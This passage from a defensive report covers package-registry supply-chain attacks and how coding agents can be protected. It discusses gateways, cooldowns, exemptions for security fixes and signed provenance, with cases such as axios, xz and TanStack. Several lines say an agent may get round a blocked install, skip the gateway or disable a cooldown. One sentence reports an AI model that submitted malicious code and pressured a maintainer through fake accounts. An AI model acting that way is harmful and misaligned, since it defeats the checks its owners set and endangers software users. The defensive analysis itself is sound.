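A gateway can also quarantine a release, holding it back until it reaches a certain age or someone has reviewed it. It can either refuse the download, which makes the install fail, or hide the release from the list npm receives, so that npm picks an older one. Varnish Software's *Varnish Artifact Firewall* offers both. Hiding suits agents better, because an agent may respond to a failed install by looking for another package or a way around the block. But hiding won't help if the project requires that exact release.

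Gateways protect only the machines that use them. Endor Labs' *Deployment models* says that an organisation with a private registry can place the gateway behind it without changing developers' machines, while other organisations have to configure each machine. A laptop that gets missed then has no protection, and an agent could bypass the gateway by naming the public registry in its install command. The organisation can prevent this by blocking direct connections to the public registry.

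A private registry that stores copies of packages creates its own gap in checking. Endor Labs' *Google Artifact Registry* warns that Google's service serves its stored copy without checking with the firewall again, and that the copies don't expire. A release that looked harmless when it was stored can therefore remain available after researchers expose it as malicious.

### The package manager

The package manager selects every release in the install, so it can check them all together. It can also read the lockfile. It has little time because the user or agent is waiting. In practice, it looks up someone else's verdict instead of analysing the code itself.

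Composer, the package manager for PHP, has had such a check built in since version 2.10, released in 2026. Its public registry is Packagist. The filter works in four steps:

1. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, scans new releases for malware. Packagist has imported its results since March 2026.
2. Packagist adds a warning to the metadata that Composer downloads for each package.
3. Composer removes the flagged releases from the set it may choose from, as Laravel News' *Malware Blocking and Dependency Policies in Composer 2.10* explains.
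4. If the project's lockfile already names a flagged release, Composer stops the install and gives the reason.

The last step is useful because, without it, machines would keep installing the version recorded in a lockfile even if it were malicious. A team might record a malicious release on the day it appears, before Aikido flags it. Once it is flagged, the filter gives an error on the next machine that tries to install from that lockfile. *Composer Says No* (2026), a talk about the feature, notes that the filter is on by default, so people who have never heard of it benefit too.

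A check in the package manager makes particular sense for PHP, because its registry, Packagist, does not normally store the code. According to Packagist, the package manager, Composer, downloads metadata from the registry and code from wherever the maintainer keeps it, usually GitHub. Packagist can remove a release from its listing but can't delete the maintainer's files.

The filter is easy to turn off. Packagist's *Composer 2.10 Release* documents a `--no-blocking` option for a single command and a setting that disables every policy. Packagist also notes that a project's own configuration file can disable the malware check, and that versions of Composer before 2.10 ignore the warnings and install flagged releases. Its paid service, Private Packagist, is a gateway that closes both of these gaps by refusing the download on the server.

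Organisations can also give Composer their own lists. According to *Composer dependency policies* (2026), a custom list has the same options for blocking, reporting and ignoring as the built-in malware list. An organisation could apply a package score by listing every release that scores above its limit.

npm takes a different approach. Since version 12, which came out on 8 July 2026, it skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them in `package.json`, as Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, explains. It also refuses dependencies from Git or a web address by default. Those sources matter here because code that comes from them never passes through the registry and its scan.

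### The pull request

When an agent proposes its change, the lockfile shows what the install added. A one-line change to the manifest can change hundreds of lines in the lockfile, because the lockfile has an entry for each new or updated release. In an npm project, each entry normally gives the package's name, exact version, source address and checksum, a short code computed from the package file's contents. The entry also shows whether the package has an install script.

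For a project that moved from axios 1.14.0 to 1.14.1, a reviewer reading the lockfile would have seen the new version number and a new package, plain-crypto-js, with an install script. This is enough to raise a question, because axios had worked for years without the package and then added it in a minor update. But few reviewers read lockfiles closely, and the lockfile doesn't show the package's code.

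The checksum matters because it fixes the package's contents, not just its version number. PyPI's incident report warns that `pip freeze`, which many Python programmers use to list their packages, records only names and versions. If someone later changed the file behind a version number, an install from that list would accept the changed file.

Scanners check the lockfile more thoroughly than people do. OpenSSF describes a free tool, OSV-Scanner, that compares the project before and after a change and reports only malware that the pull request introduces, which makes new problems easier to see. StepSecurity sells a check that fails when a changed dependency is too new, then reruns and passes once the dependency is old enough. A pull request can wait several days for this without interrupting anyone's work, unless it contains an urgent fix.

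Dependabot, GitHub's service for monitoring a project's dependencies, also warns about known malware after the code has been merged. GitHub relaunched these warnings for npm in March 2026 and had extended them to eight package registries by September, according to Cyber Security News' *GitHub Expands Supply Chain Malware Detection From npm to 8 Package Registries* (2026). The warnings help a team find malware it has already installed.

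A pull request does not record every package the agent installed while preparing it. An agent may install a package, find that it doesn't work, remove it and try another. The final lockfile then doesn't list the first package, even if its install script ran. Nor does it list a tool run once with `npx`. Many projects also test each pull request automatically as soon as it opens, and the test machine installs the packages before any person has looked, so the scan has to finish before that job starts.

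### When the agent installs first

Suppose that at 00:40 UTC on 31 March, 19 minutes after the poisoned axios release appeared, a developer asks an agent to update a project's web requests. The agent runs `npm install axios@latest` on the developer's laptop, and within two seconds the malware contacts the attacker's server. The agent edits and tests the code, then opens a pull request at about 00:50, by which time the attacker may already have the developer's credentials.

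A scan at upload could have stopped the axios attack. Socket's scanner flagged the harmful dependency six minutes after the attacker published it, and npm's current scan delays releases by about that long. A scanner as good as Socket's could therefore have blocked the dependency before the attacker published the first poisoned axios release. It is unknown whether npm's scanner would have recognised the dependency as harmful.

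The malware was removed from the registry at 03:15, far too late for this laptop. A malware blocklist in the gateway or package manager would probably not have included it yet, because the attack was only minutes old. A gateway that required releases to be at least one day old would have blocked it without any information about the malware.

npm 12 would also have protected the laptop, provided nobody had approved the new script. The harmful code was in plain-crypto-js's install script, and axios itself never loaded that package. But npm 12 does nothing against malware that runs only when a program uses the package, like the case that The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes. An agent normally runs the program soon after installing its packages, to see whether the change works.

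To protect a developer's laptop, a check has to run before the install command takes effect. *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026) also describes a GitHub extension that checks a developer's changes for flaws before a pull request exists, but the packages are usually installed by then. Agent hooks, programs that run before an agent's command and can block it, are another place to put the check.

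A check at the pull request could still have kept the poisoned release off colleagues' machines and off the server that builds the finished product, which may hold more valuable credentials than the laptop. But even if the team had rejected the change, it would have had to treat the developer's credentials as stolen.

### Central or local checks

A registry can protect millions of people with one decision, but a wrong decision also affects all of them. If npm wrongly blocks a release that fixes a serious flaw, every user of the package stays vulnerable until someone corrects the error. Its operators also can't know which users would accept more false alarms in return for more safety. They therefore have to set the blocking threshold at a level most publishers will tolerate, so some malware will get through.

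A local check can be much stricter than one at the registry. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company gateway that makes new npm and PyPI releases wait seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases of well-known tools. The company lost little because an older release was usually good enough, though this would be a dismal record for a malware detector. The same rule at npm would hold up every new release in the registry.

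Local checks can also use information that the registry doesn't have. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private one. The code may look ordinary, but the company can spot the copied name because it knows what its private packages are called. Checks that rely on central data can mistake a private package for a malicious public one with the same name. GitHub paused Dependabot's malware warnings in 2022 because this kept happening, and it still can, according to GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026).

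Most people won't set up a local check. GitHub's firewall requires a business subscription and an administrator, and many people who use coding agents have neither. Companies that host agents can set up checks for them. Replit, a service where people build software with an AI agent, sends all install commands through a gateway that blocks packages Socket has flagged. According to Replit's *Package Firewall*, the gateway covers both the user's commands and the agent's and is on by default for everyone. *Blocking malicious npm packages before and during installation* describes a similar check on Vercel's build machines.

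Such defaults are probably the best way to protect people who would never configure a gateway, but they work only on the host's machines. Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop depends on the registry's scan and the package manager's default settings. An organisation with its own developers can do better by making a gateway the only route to the registry, setting a minimum age for new releases, and providing a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

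## What does the age of a release tell, and how long should an agent wait?

The age of a release measures how long other people have had to find something wrong with it. Registries usually remove malicious releases of popular packages within hours, so an agent that waits a week before installing anything new will avoid most of them. Waiting doesn't help against malware that nobody finds, and it delays fixes for known flaws unless the waiting rule exempts them.

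### Package age and release age

A package's age counts from its first release, while a release's age counts from when that version was published. When axios was compromised, the package was more than ten years old, but the malicious release was a few minutes old. A check that trusted old packages would have let it through, whereas a cooldown would have held it back because it is based on the release's age.

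Account takeovers usually look like this, because the attacker wants the reputation of an established package. Little-known packages can also become malicious. A news story republished by Vulners describes hardhat-gas-report, an npm package published on 6 January 2023 that stayed harmless for almost eight months. On 1 September, two updates in quick succession added code to steal the keys to people's Ethereum wallets.

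Attackers know that new packages look suspicious. Maniar (2026), in *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack Analysis*, thinks this is why the axios attacker published a clean version of plain-crypto-js 18 hours before the attack. A rule against packages less than a day old would still have blocked the package, but the attacker could easily have published the clean version a month earlier.

A release can't be older than its package, so a seven-day cooldown on releases also blocks every package younger than seven days, including a hallucinated name that an attacker registered this morning. A separate check on package age is useful only if its limit is longer than that. A team might, for example, ask a person to approve any package less than three months old, because an attacker who registers a hallucinated name can leave it there until an agent asks for it.

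### How quickly people find malicious releases

The best-known evidence for cooldowns comes from *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a November 2025 blog post by William Woodruff, a security tool developer who also writes as yossarian. Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, the malicious code was available for less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, according to a passage quoted by insanitybit (2025), a blogger who disagrees with the post. The exception, a back door in xz, a compression library used across Linux systems, went undetected for about five weeks. Woodruff concluded that cooldowns offer an "80-90% reduction in exposure".

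Ten attacks are weak evidence for that conclusion. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share with a window under a week would run from about 44% to 97%. They weren't, because Woodruff could only include attacks that somebody had found. If there were ten others that nobody has found, a seven-day cooldown would have stopped eight attacks out of twenty.

The MALFEX campaign shows how long malware can last. The security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx attribute it to one person, who published 12 npm packages from August 2023 onwards. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) lists eight of them as malicious. The campaign reached the news only on 30 September 2026, when *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 2026) reported CloudSEK's findings.

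One package, function-flag, accounts for 92% of the downloads. Its latest release dates from 4 August 2025. That release and two of the other packages were still on npm on 7 October 2026, a week after the campaign made the news. A cooldown of any practical length would have let them through, and a list of known malware might have too. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that published advisories did not cover some of the threats.

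MALFEX also shows a limit of release age as a signal, because an old release can download and run new code. The install script in function-flag downloads a program from a remote server, and whoever controls that server can replace the program without publishing anything on npm. The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) describes another package linked to the campaign, imgdecode, which fetches its harmful code from GitHub.

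| Malicious release | Time available | One-day cooldown | Seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Blocks | Blocks |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Blocks | Blocks |
| axios 1.14.1, March 2026 | 2 h 53 min | Blocks | Blocks |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Blocks | Blocks |
| Nx, August 2025 | About 4 hours | Blocks | Blocks |
| xz, 2024 | About 5 weeks | Delays | Delays |
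| Ten npm packages, July to October 2025 | Nearly 4 months | Delays | Delays |
| Latest function-flag release | At least 429 days | Delays | Delays |

*Infostealer for Windows, macOS and Linux found in ten packages on npm* (heise) describes the ten packages from 2025. They hid their code well, showed a fake CAPTCHA to look authentic, and were downloaded 9,900 times in total.

If a release stays available for *T* days, a cooldown of *D* days leaves *T* − *D* days in which people can install it, or none if *D* is at least *T*. A seven-day cooldown would have cut the window for xz from about 35 days to 28. It would have done little for the latest function-flag release, cutting the window from 429 days to 422.

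Still, the long-lived packages in the table reached relatively few people. The poisoned LiteLLM releases had almost three times as many downloads in two and a half hours as all the malicious MALFEX packages had in three years. The Databricks research also found that hijacked packages accounted for nearly all exposure. Woodruff's plausible explanation is that an attacker who compromises a popular package reaches more people but gets caught sooner. His sample therefore probably overstates the share of malicious packages that a cooldown stops, but it may give a fair estimate of the share of victims a cooldown protects. An exception would be another attack like xz, which stays hidden for a long time in widely used software.

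### One day or seven?

Most of the known windows last either a few hours or more than a month, so waiting one day achieves most of what waiting seven would. The main reason to wait seven is to leave a margin for attacks that people are slow to notice, for example over a holiday. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) recommends a week because developers seldom need a release less than a week old. Semgrep sells security products, but its argument is sound.

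The case for waiting is even stronger for agents. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to recommend versions that are many months old, so an agent will rarely need a feature that appeared this week. Seven days is a sensible default, though there is little evidence that it is better than three.

### How a package manager applies a cooldown

Suppose a project accepts any 1.2.x release of a library, and its owner has set a seven-day cooldown. When the agent runs the install command, the package manager normally does the following:

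1. It asks the registry for the library's releases and the time at which each one appeared.
2. It discards every release that appeared within the last seven days.
3. From the rest, it picks the newest release that fits the project's range.
4. It repeats this for every package that the chosen release needs.

If no release is left, the install fails. That will happen with any package that is less than a week old.

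The time in step 1 comes from the registry's own records, so a publisher on npm or PyPI can't make a new release look old. Release age is less reliable for software from a Git repository. Dependabot, which also opens pull requests to update dependencies, reads the age of a GitHub Action (a reusable step in an automated workflow) from the date of the underlying commit, so a version that someone committed 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown.

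A cooldown also requires package managers to download a little more data. npm's registry normally sends them a short description of each package that leaves out release times, so they have to fetch the full description instead, which can be several megabytes for a popular package.

Step 4 matters because most packages are installed as transitive dependencies, as axios was in new Gatsby projects. A cooldown that covered only the packages in the project's own manifest would not have blocked the poisoned release there. The cooldown in pnpm, an alternative to npm, also covers transitive dependencies.

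A lockfile can bypass the cooldown. Bundler, Ruby's package manager, installs the releases that the lockfile names, whatever their age, because otherwise existing projects would stop working. So the cooldown has to be active on the machine that writes the lockfile. If a developer without a cooldown records a malicious release in the lockfile, a colleague with a cooldown can still install it.

Most tools also let users exempt packages by name. This is reasonable for a company's own packages, which it may need minutes after publishing them. It is risky for outside packages, because an exemption added for one urgent release usually stays in force for all later ones.

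People probably bypass cooldowns most often by accident. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Cal Paterson points out that a cooldown in a project's configuration doesn't apply to packages installed outside the project. In March, running `pip install litellm` in the wrong folder was enough to get the compromised release. Agents run one-off commands like this all the time, so the cooldown should be set for the whole machine or at a gateway. An agent can also turn some cooldowns off. Bundler has a `--cooldown 0` option for emergencies, and an agent may well find it after a failed install.

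### Current defaults

| Tool | Available since | Default | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | February 2026 (version 11.10.0) | No delay | Packages that npm selects |
| pnpm | September 2025 (version 10.16) | One day, since version 11 | Packages that pnpm selects, including transitive dependencies |
| Dependabot | July 2025 | Three days | Routine update pull requests; security updates skip the delay |

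An agent that runs `npm install` with the default settings has no cooldown. npm's cooldown setting, `min-release-age`, takes a number of days. pnpm's `minimumReleaseAge` takes minutes, so copying a 7 from npm to pnpm would produce a cooldown of seven minutes. Dependabot's default cooldown doesn't help an agent that installs packages itself, because it only delays the pull requests that Dependabot opens.

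Other tools use very different waiting periods. Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days before it proposes an upgrade, while the code editor VS Code waits two hours before it updates extensions. Composer had no cooldown of its own when last checked, although its developers have reserved a name for one.

Few projects had chosen a cooldown before Dependabot made it the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers the 1,462 repositories among GitHub's 10,000 most-starred that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) adopted a cooldown. Adoption grew most in March and April 2026, which the axios attack may partly explain.

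No project in the study gave up on cooldowns entirely. A few removed theirs for a while because Dependabot didn't yet support the setting for some kinds of package and stopped working. One repository's configuration had `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so its cooldown delayed nothing.

A project can set separate cooldowns for, say, its npm and Python packages. The team found 251 such settings in force. Of these, 244 set a general delay, and 64.3% of those delays were seven days. Fewer than 10% of the settings included a separate delay for major, minor or patch updates.

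The 135 choices of seven days were not all independent judgements. Of the 75 adoptions motivated purely by security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor. Woodruff wrote zizmor, which by default flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days. In all six cases where a project later lengthened its general delay, it went from three or four days to exactly seven. Tanaka and colleagues stress that their figures don't show which period is best.

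### Free-riding and upload queues

Paterson accepts that a cooldown helps the person who uses it, at least modestly. He objects that it works "by free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". People who haven't set a cooldown install the new release first, some get hacked, and the registry then removes the release before users with a cooldown would have installed it.

He would rather have the registry hold every release in an upload queue for a few days. Meanwhile, security companies could scan it, volunteers could test it, and anyone could read a public list of its changes. Debian, a version of Linux, already does something similar, keeping new packages in its "unstable" collection for two to ten days before they move to "testing".

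An upload queue has advantages over a cooldown. It would protect people who have never heard of the problem, including anyone who runs an agent with standard settings, and no agent could switch it off. It would also make stolen credentials less useful, because the registry could notify all of a project's maintainers that a release was waiting, and they would have days to report it if none of them had made it.

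Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* that Woodruff agrees queues would be preferable, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it. Woodruff also rejects the charge that cooldown users free-ride on victims. In his view, they rely on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware as fast as they can.

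The axios attack mostly supports Woodruff, because Socket's scanner caught it before there were any victims, although Huntress found it on machines that were already infected. The xz back door, by contrast, was discovered because a user of Debian's testing version noticed that logins had become slow. Datadog, which makes a scanner, says that scanners find malware only if they have rules for the particular signs an attacker leaves. Neither Paterson nor Woodruff counts how many attacks were discovered without a victim, and the dispute can't be settled without that count.

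Even if Paterson is right about who bears the risk, someone who gives up their cooldown becomes one more possible victim and makes nobody else much safer. His argument is a better reason to change the registries than for an agent's owner to install releases on their first day.

A queue would also delay legitimate changes. One reader of Brockmeier's article maintains small libraries that depend on one another, and often adds a feature to one so that the next can use it. With a three-day queue, a change that had to pass through four such libraries would take twelve days. Another reader suggested that the registry could still provide a queued release to anyone who requested its exact version number. This would solve the maintainer's problem, but an agent that copied the number from a web page could then fetch a malicious release.

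There is also a compromise that doesn't require everyone to agree. gem.coop, an independent server for Ruby packages, offers a second address that holds back each new release for 48 hours. Users get this queue by changing one line of their configuration.

### Will attackers wait too?

If cooldowns become normal, attackers will adapt. insanitybit argues that Woodruff's figures reflect conditions in which most targets update quickly, and that nobody knows how well a cooldown would work if most didn't.

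Even if every agent waits a week, malware can be found in that time, because scanners examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them. Woodruff also expects that some people will always want the newest version. If only victims detected malware, having everyone wait a week would just delay its discovery by a week.

A cleverer attacker would write malware that does nothing for the first two weeks, so that it passes the cooldown before it activates. A participant in the discussion of Woodruff's post suggested this, and added that scanners could respond by running the package with a false clock, and that attackers would then learn to get the time from the internet.

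Dormant malware would weaken cooldowns, but it has drawbacks for the attacker. The code is in the package from the first day, so a scanner that reads files may find it. The maintainers may also notice a release that they didn't make. In the axios attack, a second maintainer took action 77 minutes after the first malicious release appeared, and might have done so even if the payload had been dormant. While the malware is dormant, the attacker gains nothing from the people who install it at once, and may lose access to the account before it activates.

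In the same discussion, Woodruff conceded that his sample was biased and that every defence weakens over time. He said that even half the effect he found would have been extremely good, which seems right for a measure that takes so little effort. insanitybit would prefer package managers to stop install scripts from reading private files and using the network freely, but an organisation can restrict scripts in this way and also set a cooldown.

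### When the newest release is a security fix

A cooldown delays urgent repairs as well as harmful releases, since both are new. One of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that attackers can now use language models to work out quickly from a published fix how to exploit the flaw on machines that haven't installed it. A website that anyone can reach may need the fix within hours, while a prototype on a developer's laptop can usually wait a week.

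Exempting security fixes from the cooldown is the obvious answer but easy to get wrong. Suppose version 1.2.3 of a library has a serious flaw. On Monday at 09:00 the maintainers publish 1.2.4, which fixes it, and an advisory that lists every release before 1.2.4 as vulnerable. At 11:00 an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's credentials publishes a malicious 1.2.5. At noon an agent updates a project that uses the library.

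| Rule | What the agent installs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day cooldown without exemptions | 1.2.3 | The flaw remains for a week |
| No cooldown for packages with an advisory | 1.2.5 | Malware |
| Newest release that the advisory doesn't list as vulnerable | 1.2.5 | Malware |
| The release that first repairs the flaw | 1.2.4 | The flaw is gone |

The third rule is less careful than it sounds, because the advisory covers only releases before 1.2.4, and a vulnerability database would list no problem with 1.2.5. An attacker would even have a reason to attack at this moment, because so many people are in a hurry to update.

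An automatic exemption should therefore work like this:

1. If a release that has already passed the cooldown repairs the flaw, install that one. No exemption is necessary.
2. Otherwise, find the lowest version that repairs the flaw and fits the project's range.
3. Exempt that exact release. Keep the cooldown for every later release and for all other packages.
4. If the fix needs another package that is too new, stop and ask a person.

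The last step guards against an attack like the one on axios, where the malware was in a new dependency. If a second advisory shows that 1.2.4 is vulnerable too, the agent should repeat the steps using both advisories.

Existing tools follow this only in part. Dependabot correctly aims for the lowest version that fixes the flaw. But when it prepares a security update for a project that uses pnpm, it sets pnpm's cooldown to zero, which presumably lifts the delay for any other package pnpm has to select in the same run. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the cooldown for a package whose recorded version has an advisory. In the example, that would seem to let in 1.2.5 as well as 1.2.4. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping any release that is soon followed by a newer one, on the theory that the newer one corrects a mistake, but in the example that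 rule would skip the good release.

Cargo, Rust's package manager, has the safest design for exceptions, although its cooldown is still experimental. A user who needs a new release early has to name its exact version, and Cargo records the choice in the lockfile. Nothing else becomes exempt, and nobody has to remove the exception later.

An attacker who controls a package could abuse the exemption by publishing a malicious 1.2.4 and an advisory about a flaw in 1.2.3, so that agents install the new version without waiting. Woodruff notes that a maintainer has to approve an advisory on GitHub. This makes the attack harder for a thief who has only a publishing key, but doesn't stop one who has taken over the maintainer's whole account. An exemption should therefore require an advisory that someone outside the project has reviewed, and it should waive only the waiting period, not the other checks.

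## What do changes of maintainer, publishing records and popularity tell?

A change in who publishes a package, or how, is a useful warning sign, although most such changes are innocent. Popularity is much weaker evidence, because people can inflate it and a hijacked package keeps its popularity. A signed record proves where a release came from but not that the release is safe, and several attackers in 2026 published malware with valid records.

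### What the records show

For each release, the npm registry's metadata includes the account that published it, that account's email address at the time, and the package's maintainers. A program can compare these records with those of the previous release without downloading the package.

| Signal | Attack it may reveal | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| New maintainer | A stranger has talked the author into handing over the package | The author retires, or a company adds an employee |
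| Changed email address | A thief has taken over the account and redirected its mail | The maintainer changes jobs or mail providers |
| New publishing method | Someone is publishing by hand with stolen credentials | The automated workflow broke, or the project moved to another build service |
| Release after long silence | Someone has taken over a neglected package | The author has finally fixed a reported flaw |
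| Sole publisher | One stolen account is enough, and nobody else is watching | Most small packages have one author |
| High download count | The publisher has inflated it to make a new package look established | Build servers download the package again on every run |

A changed email address is worth checking, but an attacker can sometimes take over an account without changing the address. If a maintainer's address uses a domain that has expired, anyone can buy the domain and receive the password-reset message. Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, found 2,818 maintainer addresses on expired domains. By taking over those accounts, an attacker could have hijacked 8,494 packages.

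Having a sole publisher is a standing weakness, not a sign that an attack is under way. In September 2025, attackers put malware into 18 packages maintained by one person, Josh Junon, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Extra publishers can help, as when a second maintainer raised the alarm about axios, but they also give attackers more accounts to steal, and Zahan and colleagues list too many maintainers as a weakness. The number of publishers therefore probably deserves little weight in a score.

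### A handover, a long con and a stolen account

event-stream was a JavaScript library with around two million weekly downloads, whose author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. In 2018 a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered by email to maintain it, and Tarr gave the stranger the right to publish. Tarr's *Statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) explains that sharing such rights freely had been common practice among authors of small packages.

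On 9 September 2018, right9ctrl, a new publisher of event-stream, released version 3.3.6, which added a dependency called flatmap-stream. The dependency was harmless until 5 October, when a new version added code to steal bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet. The version range in event-stream accepted the new version automatically, and nobody noticed for more than six weeks. A check for new publishers would have flagged event-stream in September. By October event-stream itself was no longer changing, so a check also had to examine its dependencies.

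The attack on the compression library xz took much longer to prepare. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution from the account Jia Tan to October 2021. The account then submitted useful patches. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should let someone else help. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and the release with the back door in February 2024. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which an AI model submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

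A check for new publishers would have flagged xz too, but in March 2023, for a harmless release. Tan had been publishing for eleven months by the time the back door appeared, so a rule that trusts anyone with six months of clean releases would have let the backdoored release through.

Comparing the public source repository with the files that people download to build xz might also have helped. Tan put a script that activated the back door only in the download files, so the comparison would have found it, although Tan could then have tried to hide the script in the repository.

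An account takeover leaves the list of maintainers and the publisher's name unchanged. In the axios attack, the email address and the publishing method changed. Axios normally publishes version 1.x through an automated workflow that attaches a provenance attestation. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* points out that the malicious releases had no attestation because the attacker uploaded them by hand with a stolen token.

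| Signal | event-stream, 2018 | xz, 2024 | axios, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of maintainers | Changed weeks before the theft code | Changed more than a year before the back door | Unchanged |
| Publishing account | New | New to publishing in March 2023 | Unchanged |
| Email address | No known change | No known change | Changed |
| Way of publishing | No known change | Release files differed from the source | By hand, without an attestation |
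| Dependencies | New one from an unknown author | No suspicious addition | New one from an unknown author |

The group behind the axios attack also approached others, including the maintainers of the widely used packages Lodash, dotenv and Express, according to Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer who was also a target. Takeovers have continued since. In November, Socket reported one that produced malicious releases of an npm library, bee-js, and a desktop application, Swarm Desktop.

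### A 72-hour pause after an email change

npm now acts on some of these signals itself. Its 72-hour read-only period for high-impact accounts, in force since June 2026, begins when the owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code, a backup for a lost second factor. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) describes the attack that this should interrupt: a thief changes the address on a stolen account, creates a new access token and publishes malware.

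During the pause, nobody can use the account to publish, manage tokens or change who belongs to a team. npm sends an alert to the old address, so the real owner has three days to object. People can still install the account's packages.

The pause ends automatically, even if the owner never confirms the change, so an attacker can wait it out if the owner no longer reads the old mailbox. The attacker may also control that mailbox, which could easily happen after malware infects the owner's computer.

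GitHub defines high-impact accounts as those responsible for the most widely used packages, but gives no threshold. An earlier security rule covered maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents, according to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account*. In September npm extended the pause that follows the use of a recovery code to every account, according to *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026). It did not extend the pause that follows an email change, so the owner of a little-known package can still change the address and publish immediately.

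Under this rule, a release within an hour of an email change should no longer be possible on a high-impact npm account. A score that counts only email changes from the day before a release would miss an attacker who waited out the pause, so it should count changes from at least the previous week or two. On other accounts, a release minutes after an email change is still possible and is more suspicious than one a month later.

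npm is also making it harder to change these records with a stolen token. Some tokens can skip the second factor so that automated systems can use them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that, from about August, such tokens would no longer work for changing email addresses, maintainers or publishing settings.

### How trusted publishing works

An automated workflow used to need a stored token to publish a package, and anyone who stole the token could publish too. Trusted publishing replaces it with a credential that the workflow obtains each time. PyPI had the feature by 2023 and npm made it generally available in July 2025. On npm, with GitHub as the build service, it works like this:

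1. The maintainer registers a trusted publisher on npm's website by entering the GitHub account, the repository and the filename of the workflow that makes releases.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it an identity token, a short signed statement of which repository and workflow is running.
3. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the token with the registered details. If they match, npm gives the workflow a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
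4. Sigstore, a public signing service, also checks the workflow's identity and issues a short-lived certificate. The workflow uses this to sign the provenance attestation, which names the repository, the commit (the exact state of the source code) and the workflow.
5. The workflow uploads the release with its attestation, and a public log keeps a permanent record of the signature.

The maintainer does the first step only once. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) notes that an attacker can't forge an identity token, even if they know its contents. Larson explains in guidance for package registries that the aim is to reduce the need to share long-lived credentials. This protects the publisher's account but doesn't involve anyone judging the code.

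The attestation is still useful to the person installing the package, because an author can write any repository address in a package's description but can't obtain a valid attestation from a repository they don't control. A company can prevent dependency confusion by requiring that its internal packages come from its own repositories. But npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that an attestation doesn't guarantee that a package contains no malicious code. The attestation links to the source code so that people can inspect it.

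An agent can't refuse every release without an attestation, because many legitimate releases have none. The illustrative sample output in the same guide shows 74 attestations among 1,267 packages. A project that required attestations for everything probably couldn't install much of what it needs.

An attestation can be missing for many innocent reasons. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, says the most secure method for many projects is to publish from the maintainer's own computer with a strong second factor. According to npm, trusted publishing from the build service CircleCI produces no attestation, and neither does publishing from a private repository. A project that moves to CircleCI therefore loses its attestations even if nothing is wrong. An attestation can also lose its link to the source when someone deletes the repository or makes it private (GitHub, 2023).

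### Malware with valid attestations

The clearest case is TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, without stealing an npm password or token from a maintainer. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces a detailed account that Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the same day.

The attacker first copied TanStack's repository and opened a pull request from the copy. One of TanStack's workflows ran the code in each pull request to measure how it affected the size of the libraries. GitHub gave that workflow the main repository's access to a shared cache, which stores downloaded files to save time on later runs. The attacker's code put malware in the cache. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it, so a person looking at it would have seen no changes.

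Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the real release workflow, which loaded the files from the cache and ran the malware. The malware read an identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, even though npm's guide to trusted publishing describes these tokens as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused".

The resulting attestations were valid and accurate. They named TanStack's repository, usual release workflow and main branch, because the malware had run there. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build security, says nobody could have distinguished them from the attestations on legitimate releases.

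Level 2 of the SLSA standard, which npm's attestations reach, requires a hosted build service to produce a signed record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another and that the code being built can't reach the signing identity. Some reports credited the TanStack packages with level 3, but the SLSA project disagrees, arguing that a build service that met level 3 would have blocked this route. Even level 3 wouldn't stop a maintainer from approving harmful source code.

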